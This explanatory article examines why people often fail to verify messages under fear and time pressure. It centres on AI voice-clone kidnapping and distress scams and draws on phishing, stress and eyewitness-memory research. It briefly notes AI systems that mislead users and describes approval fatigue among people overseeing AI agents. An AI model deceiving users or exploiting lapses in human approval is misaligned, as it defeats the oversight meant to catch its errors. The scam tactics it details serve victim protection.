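# Human checking under emotional stress and its limits as a safeguard against AI deception

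## What checking a message requires, and what emotional arousal is

Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a message, voice, image or request is what it appears to be before acting on it. People rely on it to catch criminals who use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate a relative or a company, and to catch AI systems that sometimes mislead their users. Filters and other software stop some of this material. The rest reaches people who have to notice that something is wrong, and who may be frightened, angry, excited or short of time.

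Several common defences leave the final step to that person. Public agencies advise people to look for flaws in synthetic images and voices. Some platforms label AI-generated media, but a label on a fake photograph protects only a viewer who sees it and then declines to pass the photograph on. Chatbots often carry a notice that answers may contain errors and that the reader should verify the sources. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email, commonly ask a human to approve an action before they take it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares the research literature with commercial products, found that the commercial agents relied on user approval. It also found that the only alternative was often a language model that reviews requests automatically, over which users may have little control.

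### The four steps of checking

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, illustrates the problem with the example of a phone call to a grandparent. A panicked voice that sounds like the grandson's says that he has wrecked the car and landed in jail, and that money would help. The voice may be a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that a program generates from a recording to sound like a particular person. Such calls continue. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) describes the same frantic call and notes that a few seconds of audio from social media can be enough to produce the voice.

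To keep the money, the grandparent has to get through four steps.

1. Doubting the message. The thought has to occur that the caller might not be the grandson. This depends partly on source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a memory or piece of information came from.
2. Deciding to check. The grandparent has to choose to test the story while the caller pleads for speed.
3. Carrying out the check. ClickOnDetroit's *Stealing your voice* (2023) passes on the FTC's advice, which is to call the relative on a number that the family already has, and to try other relatives or friends if nobody answers.
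4. Acting on the result. If the grandson picks up at home, the grandparent has to believe him and refuse to pay.

The check fails if any one step fails. A grandparent who doesn't doubt the voice won't call to check. One who does doubt it may still pay, fearing that a phone call would waste time the grandson does not have. Calling back the number on the display may reach the criminal again. Even a grandparent who calls the grandson's own number may pay out of fear if he doesn't answer. If a person got through each of the four steps nine times in ten, and the steps were independent, the whole check would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 of the time, or about two times in three.

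The closest precedent for this breakdown comes from research on phishing, which uses fraudulent emails that pose as genuine ones. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first noticed small oddities, then became suspicious and investigated, and then dealt with the email. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, split the process further into noticing, expecting, suspecting, investigating, deciding and acting. They asked 297 Americans without technical training about one suspicious email that each remembered.

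Of these people, 24% did no investigation. The most common step was a closer look at the sender's address, which 36% took. Only 18% did anything outside the email to learn more about the sender, and 6% tried to phone. About 5% investigated a suspicious link by clicking on it. At the end, 17% were still unsure whether the email was safe. These figures probably overstate how well people ordinarily check, because the survey admitted only people who could recall a suspicious email, so all of them had already begun to doubt one. The respondents were also calm. No emotion the survey asked about, from nervousness to terror, averaged above 2.2 on a five-point scale.

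One respondent's story shows how far a person can go without any doubt. A message had locked the respondent's computer and demanded a $200 fine, and a caller then sent the respondent to a local shop for gift cards. The respondent stayed on the line and had the cards at the till when the clerk, who was not on the call, raised the first doubt by saying it was a scam.

### Cue-based and independent checks

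Another respondent in that survey received a fraud alert by email with a number to call. The number did not match the one on file, but the respondent called it anyway, and the person who answered began asking for identifying details. The respondent hung up and called the company on a familiar number. The alert turned out to be genuine but badly written.

The two calls were different kinds of check. A cue-based check judges a message by its own features, such as its spelling or how a voice sounds. An independent check uses a channel or a secret that the sender does not control. Comparing the number in the email with the one on file had raised a doubt, but calling the emailed number could not have settled it, because a criminal who wrote the email would also have answered the phone. The call to the familiar number was a callback, an independent check that involves ending the contact and reaching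 the person or firm again through a channel one already has. A passphrase, a secret word or question that a family agrees on in advance, is also an independent check.

Official advice mixes the two kinds of check. *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, recommends looking for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows, and listening closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. It also recommends a secret family word, and hanging up to call the organisation directly. The cue-based checks deserve less trust because they lose value as the tools improve. The warning itself notes that generative AI can correct the human errors that used to give a fraud away. A callback works equally well against a crude fake and a perfect one, but it takes longer, somebody has to answer, and the person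 has to interrupt a distressing conversation to start it.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, compared the two approaches by watching 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live web pages. These included articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small splinter group that had broken away over adoption by same-sex couples. Historians and students tended to stay on the page and were often taken in by its logo and domain name. Fact checkers left almost at once, one after eight seconds, to see what others wrote about the organisation. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the quality of their conclusions about the splinter group's site, fact checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. The sample was small, and the fact checkers do this for a living.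 The researchers had also asked everyone to evaluate the sites, so participants did not have to become suspicious on their own.

### Arousal, stress, time pressure and load

Emotional arousal is the degree to which an emotion activates a person. Psychologists treat it as separate from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* uses a scheme from the psychologist James Russell, in which elation combines high arousal with pleasure, anger combines high arousal with displeasure, and sadness combines low arousal with displeasure. A fake lottery win and a fake kidnapping can therefore produce similar arousal, even though one feels pleasant and the other unpleasant.

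Acute stress is narrower than emotional arousal. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the reaction to a threat or demand that the organism perceives as more than it can cope with. Acute stress usually brings high arousal, but someone elated because they believe they have won a lottery is aroused without being under threat. Time pressure is having, or feeling that one has, too little time. Cognitive load is the amount of a person's attention and working memory (the small store of information the mind can hold and use at once) that other tasks take up.

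The mental load of doing two tasks at once depends on which tasks they are. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) describes an experiment in which typists could copy a written text accurately while repeating a spoken message aloud, but did badly at both tasks when they had to type from dictation while reading a text aloud. A caller who never stops talking may interfere in the same way with the listener's attempt to think of a question.

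A distress call, in which someone posing as a relative in danger or as the relative's captor demands money immediately, can impose all of these conditions together. Researchers vary them one at a time because different safeguards relieve different conditions. For instance, delaying a payment removes time pressure but may not reduce fear.

Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, gave 226 people an online route-planning task and varied time pressure in three ways. People had either 25 or 35 minutes, and their waits averaged either 10 or 50 seconds. Everyone saw some maps with a message that the trial was urgent and others with a message that it was not. Less time and longer waits reduced the number of routes people finished, but did not reliably raise the stress they reported. The urgent message raised reported stress by about 9 points on a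 100-point scale and shortened planning time by about 12%, although it did not reduce the time available. Planning a route on a screen is a mild task, but the result suggests that a caller who says "hurry" adds stress that a deadline alone does not.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, separated the effects of stress and memory load. Half of their 42 pilots did an interview and mental arithmetic on camera, in front of two stern, uniformed experts, while the other half did an easy, relaxed version. All of them then judged whether each digit in a series matched an earlier one. As the memory load rose, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% to 88%. Stress had no overall effect, and at the middle load the stressed pilots were slightly more accurate than the others, at 95% against 92%. All the pilots were men aged 21 to 25, and they did the memory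 task after the interview, when their heart rates had partly recovered, so the study does not show how stress would affect a parent in the middle of a threatening call.

Time pressure and a light memory task also had different effects in tests on deceptive material. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, found that people who had to judge emails faster made more errors. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports no systematic change in how well listeners detected fake voices while doing a light memory task.

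### How the stress response unfolds

The body responds to a threat in two overlapping waves. *Learning and memory under stress* describes a fast wave that begins within seconds and releases adrenaline-type messengers, which prepare the body for fight or flight. The slow wave raises the hormone cortisol. According to *Acute Stress Alters Auditory Selective Attention in Humans Independent of HPA*, cortisol takes at least several minutes to start rising, and its effects can continue after the hormone has decayed. Cortisol also changes gene activity in brain cells, and Sarmiento and colleagues put the start of those effects at about 60 minutes.

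Thinking changes along with the hormones. Krugers and Joëls (2025), in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, conclude that for about the first 15 minutes stress raises vigilance and attention to salient things but suppresses higher cognitive functions, so people fall back on simple, habitual strategies. More than an hour later, the slow wave of hormones favours flexible and rational decisions. Someone told by a caller to pay within minutes therefore decides during the early phase. These timings are rough because the review draws mainly on experiments with male animals, and a criminal who keeps renewing the threat may restart the early phase.

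Stress in the early phase makes thinking more rigid, but not worse in every way. In experiments that Krugers and Joëls summarise, people and rodents had to find a target using either the layout of the surroundings or a marker right beside it. Stress pushed them towards using the marker. They still found the target, but this approach is less flexible, which is a disadvantage when the situation changes. This gives some reason to expect that frightened people will manage a rehearsed check better than one they have to invent on the spot. Montañez and colleagues describe a related narrowing of attention, in which a reader fixed on the alarming text of an email may overlook the suspicious address above it.

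General findings like these do not predict any particular decision. Sarmiento and colleagues list studies that used the same stress test and the same measure of risk-taking but variously found that stress reduced risk-taking, increased it or left it unchanged.

### Sensitivity, criterion and base rate

A person judging voices or emails can mistakenly accept a fake or reject something real. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two sources of these errors. Sensitivity is how well the person tells real from fake, and the criterion is how readily the person says "fake". In a task of spotting fakes, calling a fake "fake" is a hit and calling something real "fake" is a false alarm. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the measure of sensitivity, d′, as *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance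 from the middle of a bell curve. The criterion is usually measured as *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

Suppose that four listeners each hear 100 cloned voices and 100 genuine ones. The figures are invented.

| Listener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 | 160 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 48 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 147 |
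| Trusting | 52 | 5 | 1.7 | +0.8 | 147 |
| Poor at telling them apart | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 120 |

For the balanced listener, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.7. The suspicious and trusting listeners distinguish real from cloned voices equally well, and differ only in what they do when uncertain. The suspicious listener catches nearly every fake but also hangs up on almost half of the genuine callers.

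What a safeguard can achieve depends on whether fear shifts people's criterion or lowers their sensitivity. If fear only makes people more trusting, a warning to be suspicious can counteract it. If fear makes them worse at telling real messages from fake ones, the same warning helps them catch more fakes but also leads them to reject more messages from real relatives. The criterion can shift on its own. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching for rare targets raised more false alarms after false "bad" feedback, with no significant change in sensitivity.

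The base rate is the share of messages of a given kind that are false. It affects how often a verdict of "fake" is right. In the table, half the voices are fake, and the balanced listener's "fake" verdicts are right 80% of the time. If only 10 calls in 1,000 were fake, the same listener would catch 8 of them and wrongly reject 198 of the 990 genuine calls, so only 8 of 206 alarms, about 4%, would be correct.

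Laboratory tests rarely reproduce this. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails and acknowledges that most inboxes hold far fewer phishing emails. Its participants also knew the purpose of the study and had no time limit, which would tend to make them more careful than they are at home.

A person's judgement of whether a call is genuine depends heavily on what kind of call they take it to be. Nearly all calls in a grandson's voice are genuine. The share of fakes is surely far higher among calls in which a relative in trouble wants money by wire, cryptocurrency or gift card, payment methods that the FTC lists as possible signs of a scam. A listener who recognises this pattern may learn more from it than from the voice.

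Montañez and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to attacks that come less often, and that performance on many tasks declines within 30 to 60 minutes of continuous watching. People who approve AI agents' actions face both problems, because most requests are harmless and they keep coming. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

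## A false kidnapping call in California, 2026

On 14 May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran from Martinez, California, spent about five and a half hours on the phone with a man who claimed to be holding her daughter, Sarah. She and her husband sent him $5,400. Sarah was at work. Del Mastro's written testimony for a 29 July hearing of the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging is the fullest record of the day, and it differs in places from the press reports. For instance, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) places the end of the day at a grocery store, while the testimony places it at a Walmart.

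### The call

According to Del Mastro (2026), in *The Worst Day of My Life*, the phone rang at 10:22 a.m. and showed a number with no name. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and apologising to her mother. She wrote in capitals in her testimony that this was her daughter's voice. The man came back on and said her daughter, Sarah, had witnessed a drug deal and that his boss, the head of a Mexican cartel, had told him to take her. He demanded $20,000 and hinted that he would otherwise sell Sarah for sex.

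Del Mastro dressed, mouthed to her husband Paul that kidnappers had Sarah, and left the house with the man still on the line. He told her to keep the phone charged and said she would never see her daughter again if they lost touch. She told Quigley that the caller also asked whether anyone was with her and kept ordering her not to speak.

He first asked for $2,500. She had $2,000, and sent it to Mexico from a Walmart through MoneyGram, a money-transfer service. When she texted him a picture of the receipt, he claimed there had been an error and she would have to send the money again and be reimbursed. She couldn't, so he went back to the missing $500, which she had in another account. By then she had locked her keys in the car, and she called Paul to collect her. The man could now get money from Paul's bank accounts as well as hers. She failed to send the $500 from a Safeway supermarket but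 managed it at a Walgreens pharmacy, and Paul then sent $1,700.

About four hours in, Del Mastro heard the voice again, saying sadly that she was sorry and loved her mother. A second, harsher man took over and threatened all of them. The callers demanded another $2,000, and the couple bargained them down to the $1,200 they had left. All the transfers were for cash pickup, so the money was gone almost at once.

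The caller kept moving the promised release from shop to shop in Martinez and nearby Pittsburg. At the last one, the caller said that Sarah was at the front entrance and that her mother should call her. Nobody was there. Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who answered quietly that she was at work and asked what was going on.

Once he had the last of the money, the criminal suggested the call that exposed the fraud. Del Mastro made it because she couldn't find her daughter, and she told Quigley that she had not questioned the story at all. If she had made the same call at half past ten that morning, the couple would have lost no money.

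### Which step each tactic blocked

Del Mastro did not analyse the caller's methods in her testimony, so the effects in this table are inferences from what she described.

| What the caller did | Likely effect | Step of checking it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about panic attacks, then put on a crying voice | Gave her a reason in advance for the voice to sound strange, and left her to identify it | Doubting |
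| Threatened death and sexual violence | Made any test of the story look dangerous to Sarah | Deciding to check |
| Invented errors, new sums and new meeting places | Kept her driving and solving small problems | Doubting and deciding |
| Kept the line open for hours | Removed the chance to hang up and call back | Carrying out the check |
| Forbade her to talk in shops and listened in | Kept the story from anyone who might recognise it | Doubting, by someone else |
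| Put the voice on again after four hours | Renewed her belief before the final demand | Doubting |

The threats deserve more weight than the voice. If a mother believes that checking might get her daughter killed and that paying costs $2,000, she is not foolish to pay. A fair amount of doubt would not change her choice. She would choose differently only if she realised she could check without the caller knowing, for example by texting Sarah from another phone.

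The open line did not stop Del Mastro from calling her husband, Paul, about the keys, although she does not explain how she did so with the man listening. She could probably have reached her daughter as well, but by then nothing in the story had given her a reason to try.

Sarah's mother had no trouble with the fourth step, acting on the result. She believed Sarah within moments of her answering. It is much less certain that she would have believed a text message or a voicemail greeting at eleven in the morning.

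### Why her husband's presence did not help

A second person in the house should be a safeguard, because they can phone to check the story when the victim cannot. Paul Cicco was at home when the call began, and no criminal was listening to him. His wife had just left in distress, and for some time he was free to use his phone.

He got only a few mouthed words, and Del Mastro writes that he had no idea where she was going or what was happening, only that it was serious. If he understood the words at all, he learned her conclusion but none of the evidence for it. He had not heard the voice or the odd opening question, so he had nothing to find suspicious. Del Mastro does not mention him trying to ring Sarah.

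When Paul joined his wife in the car, the man gave him the same orders. He threatened them both and made them stay silent, so they could not discuss what was happening. Paul then sent $2,900, more than his wife had sent.

Two people protect each other only if their judgements are partly independent. As an invented example, suppose each has a 30% chance of doubting such a call. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one doubts it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If the second adopts the first's belief, the chance stays at 30%. The shop clerk who interrupted the gift-card purchase in the phishing survey was judging independently. At the Senate hearing, according to Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors*, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association stressed the role bank staff can play when an older customer seems frightened,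 secretive or coached. Del Mastro mentions no clerk who questioned her.

### Whether the voice was a clone

Nobody has published proof that the voice was cloned with AI. Del Mastro testified that she heard her daughter's voice, but never mentioned AI or cloning. Others attributed the voice to AI with varying certainty. Quigley wrote on 24 May that the scammers had used AI to mimic the daughter's voice. Two days later Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, wrote only of "suspected" AI. The programme for the July hearing, the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), lists Del Mastro as the victim of an AI-enabled scam. In October Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, again stated the cloning as fact. None of these accounts describes a recording of the call or a forensic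 analysis, and the Martinez police were still investigating in May.

The voice could plausibly have been cloned. Arshad cites a test by McAfee, a security firm that sells protection against such scams, in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. She also cites a 2025 Consumer Reports finding that four of six popular cloning products let its researchers copy a voice from public audio without any technical check that the speaker had consented. Del Mastro recognised the voice twice, hours apart.

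The other explanation is that an accomplice cried into the phone. Criminals made fake kidnapping calls before cloning tools existed. The voice spoke only a few short phrases each time, mostly through sobs the first time, and crying hides much of what makes a voice recognisable. The man had also told her whose voice to expect. Without a recording, any guess about which explanation is right, including mine, would be worth little.

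Under either explanation, the mother needed a test that did not depend on the voice. Listening harder could not have exposed a good clone, and if the voice was an actress's, fear and expectation were enough to make the mother believe a crude fake. Del Mastro's family now shares locations by phone, which provides such a test, and Arshad's article recommends a passphrase.

### Two people who nearly paid

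Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, had a similar call on 20 January 2023. Gizmodo reports that she was picking up her younger daughter from dance practice when an unknown number called, and she heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter, Brie, crying. Brie was away from home at the time. A man then came on the line and threatened to drug and assault Brie and leave her in Mexico if DeStefano told anyone or called the police, according to testimony quoted by The Daily Wire. Courthouse News reports that the men wanted $50,000 in cash and told her to get into a van with a bag over her head to deliver it.

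Unlike Del Mastro, DeStefano had other people within earshot. She told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in June 2023 that one of the mothers around her called the emergency services, and that the dispatcher recognised the call as a known scam using copied voices. DeStefano heard this correct warning during the call but could not take it in, because she was certain that she had heard her daughter's cry. She remained certain until her husband was on the phone and had Brie safe beside him.

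Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told the Senate Aging Committee in November 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son Brett. The caller was crying and said he had been in a car accident, broken his nose, hurt a pregnant woman and been arrested. A supposed public defender then asked for $9,000 in bail money. Schildhorn called his daughter-in-law to tell her. His son soon called him by video, and Schildhorn could see that his nose was not broken.

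In all three cases contact with the real relative ended the deception, but none of the targets had set out to test the story. Del Mastro was looking for her daughter outside a shop, Schildhorn was telling the family about the emergency, and other people checked on DeStefano's behalf. The payments in Martinez stopped only because the couple ran out of money. Schildhorn and DeStefano kept their money because news of the emergency reached someone outside the call who could find the missing person. The caller's insistence on silence therefore seems to be his most valuable tactic.

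### How common such calls are

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and is the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately. PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, and distress scams that used cloned voices accounted for a little more than $5 million, or about 0.6%.

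These sums are too low. The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, so it would miss a victim who never suspected a clone. Most victims also do not complain to the FBI.

Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, a cross-industry group. About 6% said a scammer had deceived them into losing money during 2025, which scales up to 15 million people. Their estimated losses total roughly $68 billion, but the range of uncertainty is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses drive the average. Half of the scams cost $500 or less.

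Only 7% of the scams in the survey were reported to federal law enforcement, and 13% to either federal law enforcement or the FTC. Among people who reported to nobody, 75% thought reporting would not get their money back, and 58% said they did not know where to report. Scams with larger losses reached the federal authorities more often, at 20% for those of $2,000 or more and 3% for those under $125. In a later survey described by ASIS International, 15% of victims reported to federal law enforcement.

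If between 7% and 15% of distress-scam losses were reported to the FBI, the true losses for 2025 would be between $33 million and $71 million. This correction is crude because the percentages count scams, not dollars, and it leaves out victims who didn't realize AI was used. Even with the correction, losses from distress calls are far below those from investment fraud, which victims also under-report. Distress calls account for a small share of the money lost to AI fraud, but they are worth studying closely because they put so much pressure on a person at once.

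Gallup found similar rates of victimisation across age groups. Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports larger differences by education, with 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree scammed against 4% of those with one. In the FBI's figures, older people lost more money per complaint. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but accounted for 39% of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint against $40,000 overall, possibly because they have more savings to lose. Del Mastro's age is therefore a poor explanation for why she believed the call.

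Gallup's respondents thought that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. That figure comes from 472 people whose households had been scammed, so it represents fewer than 60 reports, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was used.

This evidence, including the three cases above, doesn't show how often a frightened parent sees through a distress call. Senate committees chose these witnesses because their stories were alarming, so a parent who quickly recognized the fraud and hung up would not have been invited to testify. The witnesses were also recalling a frightening event weeks or years later. Their accounts can show that a capable adult may believe such a call for hours, and how. Gallup's survey counted only people who lost money, so it would not include DeStefano or Schildhorn.

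## Memory and judgement after mock interrogation: the military survival-school studies

Deborah Del Mastro testified about the kidnapping call about eleven weeks after it happened, and nearly everything the public knows about the voice comes from her memory. Researchers can rarely check a memory like that, because nobody has a record of what the victim heard. US military survival schools make such a check possible. They teach service members to evade capture and withstand captivity, and the course includes a mock prisoner-of-war camp where instructors interrogate the trainees harshly. The schools know who interrogated whom, so a researcher can compare what a trainee remembers with what happened. Charles Morgan, a psychiatrist at Yale University, ran several studies at these schools.

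### Recognising an interrogator

Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested 509 service members. Each went through two interrogations by different people, one highly stressful with physical confrontation and one milder without it. About a day later, the trainees tried to identify their interrogators. Some viewed a live line-up, some viewed a set of photographs shown together, and others viewed photographs one at a time.

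In a live line-up, 62% of trainees picked the right person after the milder interrogation and 30% after the harsher one. When trainees saw photographs one at a time, the figures were 76% and 49%. These numbers come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE*, which summarises a newspaper report of the study. Police1, a news site for police officers, reports that 34% picked correctly from a photo spread after the harsher interrogation, and that a minority of trainees did better under high stress than under low stress.

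The trainees had a long look at their interrogators, so poor visibility does not explain the failures. Stress made a large difference, but so did the way the researchers tested recognition. After the harsher interrogation, trainees who saw photographs one at a time did 19 percentage points better than those who saw a live line-up. A common explanation is that witnesses who see all the faces together tend to choose the one that looks most like the culprit, whereas those who see one face at a time have to compare each with memory.

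According to the Death Penalty Information Center, trainees who were absolutely positive were no more likely to be right than those who expressed some doubt. Del Mastro's certainty that she heard her daughter is therefore weak evidence that the voice was her daughter's.

Morgan has suggested that people under severe threat may detach emotionally from what is happening, which could stop the brain from storing it normally. Ordinary memory for faces still seems to matter. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2007) exposed 53 Army personnel to interrogation stress and tested them 48 hours later. Those who scored higher on a standard, non-threatening test of face memory were also more accurate about the interrogator.

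### Changing the memory afterwards

The 2004 study measured how well trainees remembered a face when nobody had tried to distort their memory of it. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) recruited 861 Navy and Marine personnel and gave trainees false information after the event.

About 12 hours into captivity, each trainee spent roughly half an hour alone in a lit room with an instructor they did not know. The trainee had to hold eye contact and keep their head lower than the instructor's. The instructor could respond to a lapse with slaps, punches to the abdomen or a slam against the wall. In the group's earlier work at the school, trainees' stress hormones rose higher than those of people landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time. About 36 hours after the interrogation, the trainees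 filled in a questionnaire about it and looked at nine photographs. None showed any trainee's interrogator, and the supervisor told everyone that their interrogator might not be pictured.

A control group of 158 trainees received no misinformation. Another 372 answered a questionnaire with leading questions, such as a request to describe the telephone in the interrogation room. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher visited another 85 in their isolation cells and gave each a photograph of a man who had played no part in the interrogation. While the trainee looked at it, the researcher asked whether the interrogator had provided food or a blanket, or had let the trainee speak to other prisoners. No one told the trainees that the man in the photograph was the interrogator.

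The remaining 246 watched a video of a propaganda lecture they had attended in the camp. The researchers had edited two of the three versions to show the instructors with automatic weapons or rocket-propelled grenades.

| False detail | Share who reported it without misinformation | Share who reported it after misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator wore glasses | 2.5% | 20% |
| Telephone in the room | 10% | 98% |
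| False details of the interrogator's uniform | 22% | 85% |
| Interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| The man in the photograph was the interrogator | 8% | 76% |
| Weapons at the lecture, after a video with unfamiliar instructors | 5% | 11% |
| Weapons at the lecture, after a video with familiar instructors | 5% | 51% |

Of the 85 trainees who had seen the man's photograph in their cells, 65 (76%) later picked him out of the nine, compared with 13 of the 158 controls (8%). But 84 of the controls (53%) identified somebody innocent, so they too were willing to identify someone on weak evidence, which signal detection theory calls a loose criterion.

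The telephone figure probably overstates how many memories changed. A tired trainee who reads an instruction to describe the telephone may assume there was one and fill in a colour. Morgan and colleagues had no time to interview trainees afterwards, so they could not tell whether trainees' memories had changed or only their beliefs. The photograph result is harder to dismiss, because those trainees answered neutral questions and had explicit permission to reject all nine faces.

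The videos come closest to the problem of a cloned voice. Videos that falsely showed strangers with weapons had little effect, and the difference between 5% and 11% was not statistically significant. When the videos showed instructors the trainees knew carrying the same weapons, half the trainees remembered the weapons. The trainees had reason to trust footage that appeared to show their own class and instructors, and the researchers suspect that the instructors' authority contributed to the effect. A relative's voice may likewise lend credibility to a story that the listener would doubt from a stranger.

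All 861 trainees were under stress, so the study cannot show that stress made them more suggestible. Misinformation also distorts the memories of calm people who watch a film of a car accident in a laboratory. The study does show that misinformation can distort memories of a frightening, personal and recent event, even among people whom the military trains to resist propaganda.

### How people judge where a memory came from

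Source monitoring, on which the first step of checking partly depends, may explain the photograph result. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account, in which people infer a memory's origin from its qualities because memories are not labelled with their origin. These qualities include how much sight and sound the memory contains, whether it comes with a place and time, how much emotion goes with it, and whether it includes traces of the effort of imagining. Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail and context than memories of imagined ones.

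Most of these inferences are quick and rest on the general feel of the memory. People can also reason more slowly about whether a memory is plausible given what else they know. For instance, someone might recall seeing a friend at a party, then realise the friend was abroad that month. This slower reasoning takes time and attention, so people often skip it. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples of the resulting errors, such as telling a joke to the person who told it to you.

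A trainee who picked the man in the photograph had seen that face in the camp, within about an hour of a beating, while someone talked about the interrogator. The memory was vivid and had the right place, time and emotion. Only its connection to the interrogation was false, and the trainee would be likely to infer that connection quickly.

A fake voice exploits the same habit in a slightly different way. The listener really does hear crying, and her fear is real, but she has to infer who produced the sound. She would normally use detail and emotion as evidence, and a good clone supplies both. Plausibility is the best remaining clue from the call itself, and a caller can prepare for that too, as Del Mastro's caller did with his question about panic attacks. Johnson and her colleagues developed the account mainly for memory, so applying it to a live voice is an extension, although the listener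 also has to judge where something came from.

### What arousal strengthens and what it weakens

Emotional arousal has mixed effects on memory. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that as arousal rises, people use a narrower range of cues and drop the peripheral ones first. This can help with a simple task, because the first cues to go are distractions. At higher arousal, people begin to lose cues they need.

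Early laboratory work on witnesses fitted this idea fairly well. Schooler and Eich (2000), in *Memory for Emotional Events*, describe a 1978 experiment in which people who watched a film of a physical assault answered questions about what they saw less accurately than people who watched a film of a verbal exchange. In a 1982 experiment, seeing a murder in a film impaired viewers' memory for details shown earlier in the film.

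Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland refined the idea in 2011 under the name arousal-biased competition. In their account, arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, because it stands out or matters to the person's goals, and weakens whatever does not. Easterbrook's account implies that an aroused person will tend to lose details at the edge of a scene, whereas Mather and Sutherland's implies that the person may remember those details very well if they bear on their goals.

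In a distress call, the crying and the threat take priority over details that could make a listener doubt the caller, such as an unfamiliar number, an odd opening question or the call coming on a working day. Arousal would therefore hinder the first step of checking, which is noticing a reason to doubt, more than it would hinder hearing the call itself.

The survival-school descriptions fit these theories only in part. All 861 trainees in the 2013 study got the interrogator's sex right and 97% got his or her race right, but 63% got the eye colour wrong, 60% the facial hair and 58% the shape of the face. The trainees had to look the interrogator in the eye throughout, so narrowed attention alone would predict good memory of the face. Arousal-biased competition might explain the errors if a trainee's real priority was to avoid the next blow, but the theory is hard to test when researchers identify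 the priority only after seeing the results.

Every trainee who misjudged the interrogator's height or build remembered someone taller or bigger than the real person. Morgan and colleagues do not explain why. Trainees had to keep their heads lower than the interrogator's, so they all looked up at the person hitting them, which may explain the height errors.

Other findings go against the idea that emotion mainly damages memory. The review *How to improve eyewitness testimony research* notes that people tend to see emotion as a source of memory errors, but that studies do not always support this view. In the experiment in *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, people experienced an event, went through either a stressful or a neutral procedure, and then received misleading information about the event. The stressed people accepted less of the misinformation.

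This last result bears on scam calls, because the caller also frightens the target before making suggestions. One possible reason for it is that stressed people took in less of the misleading material. If so, a frightened mother may keep her memory of her daughter's voice intact. The criminal can still deceive her, because he only needs her to accept a voice that resembles her daughter's.

### Average effects across many studies

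Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments into one average. They usually express it as an effect size, which measures the gap between two groups in units of the normal spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

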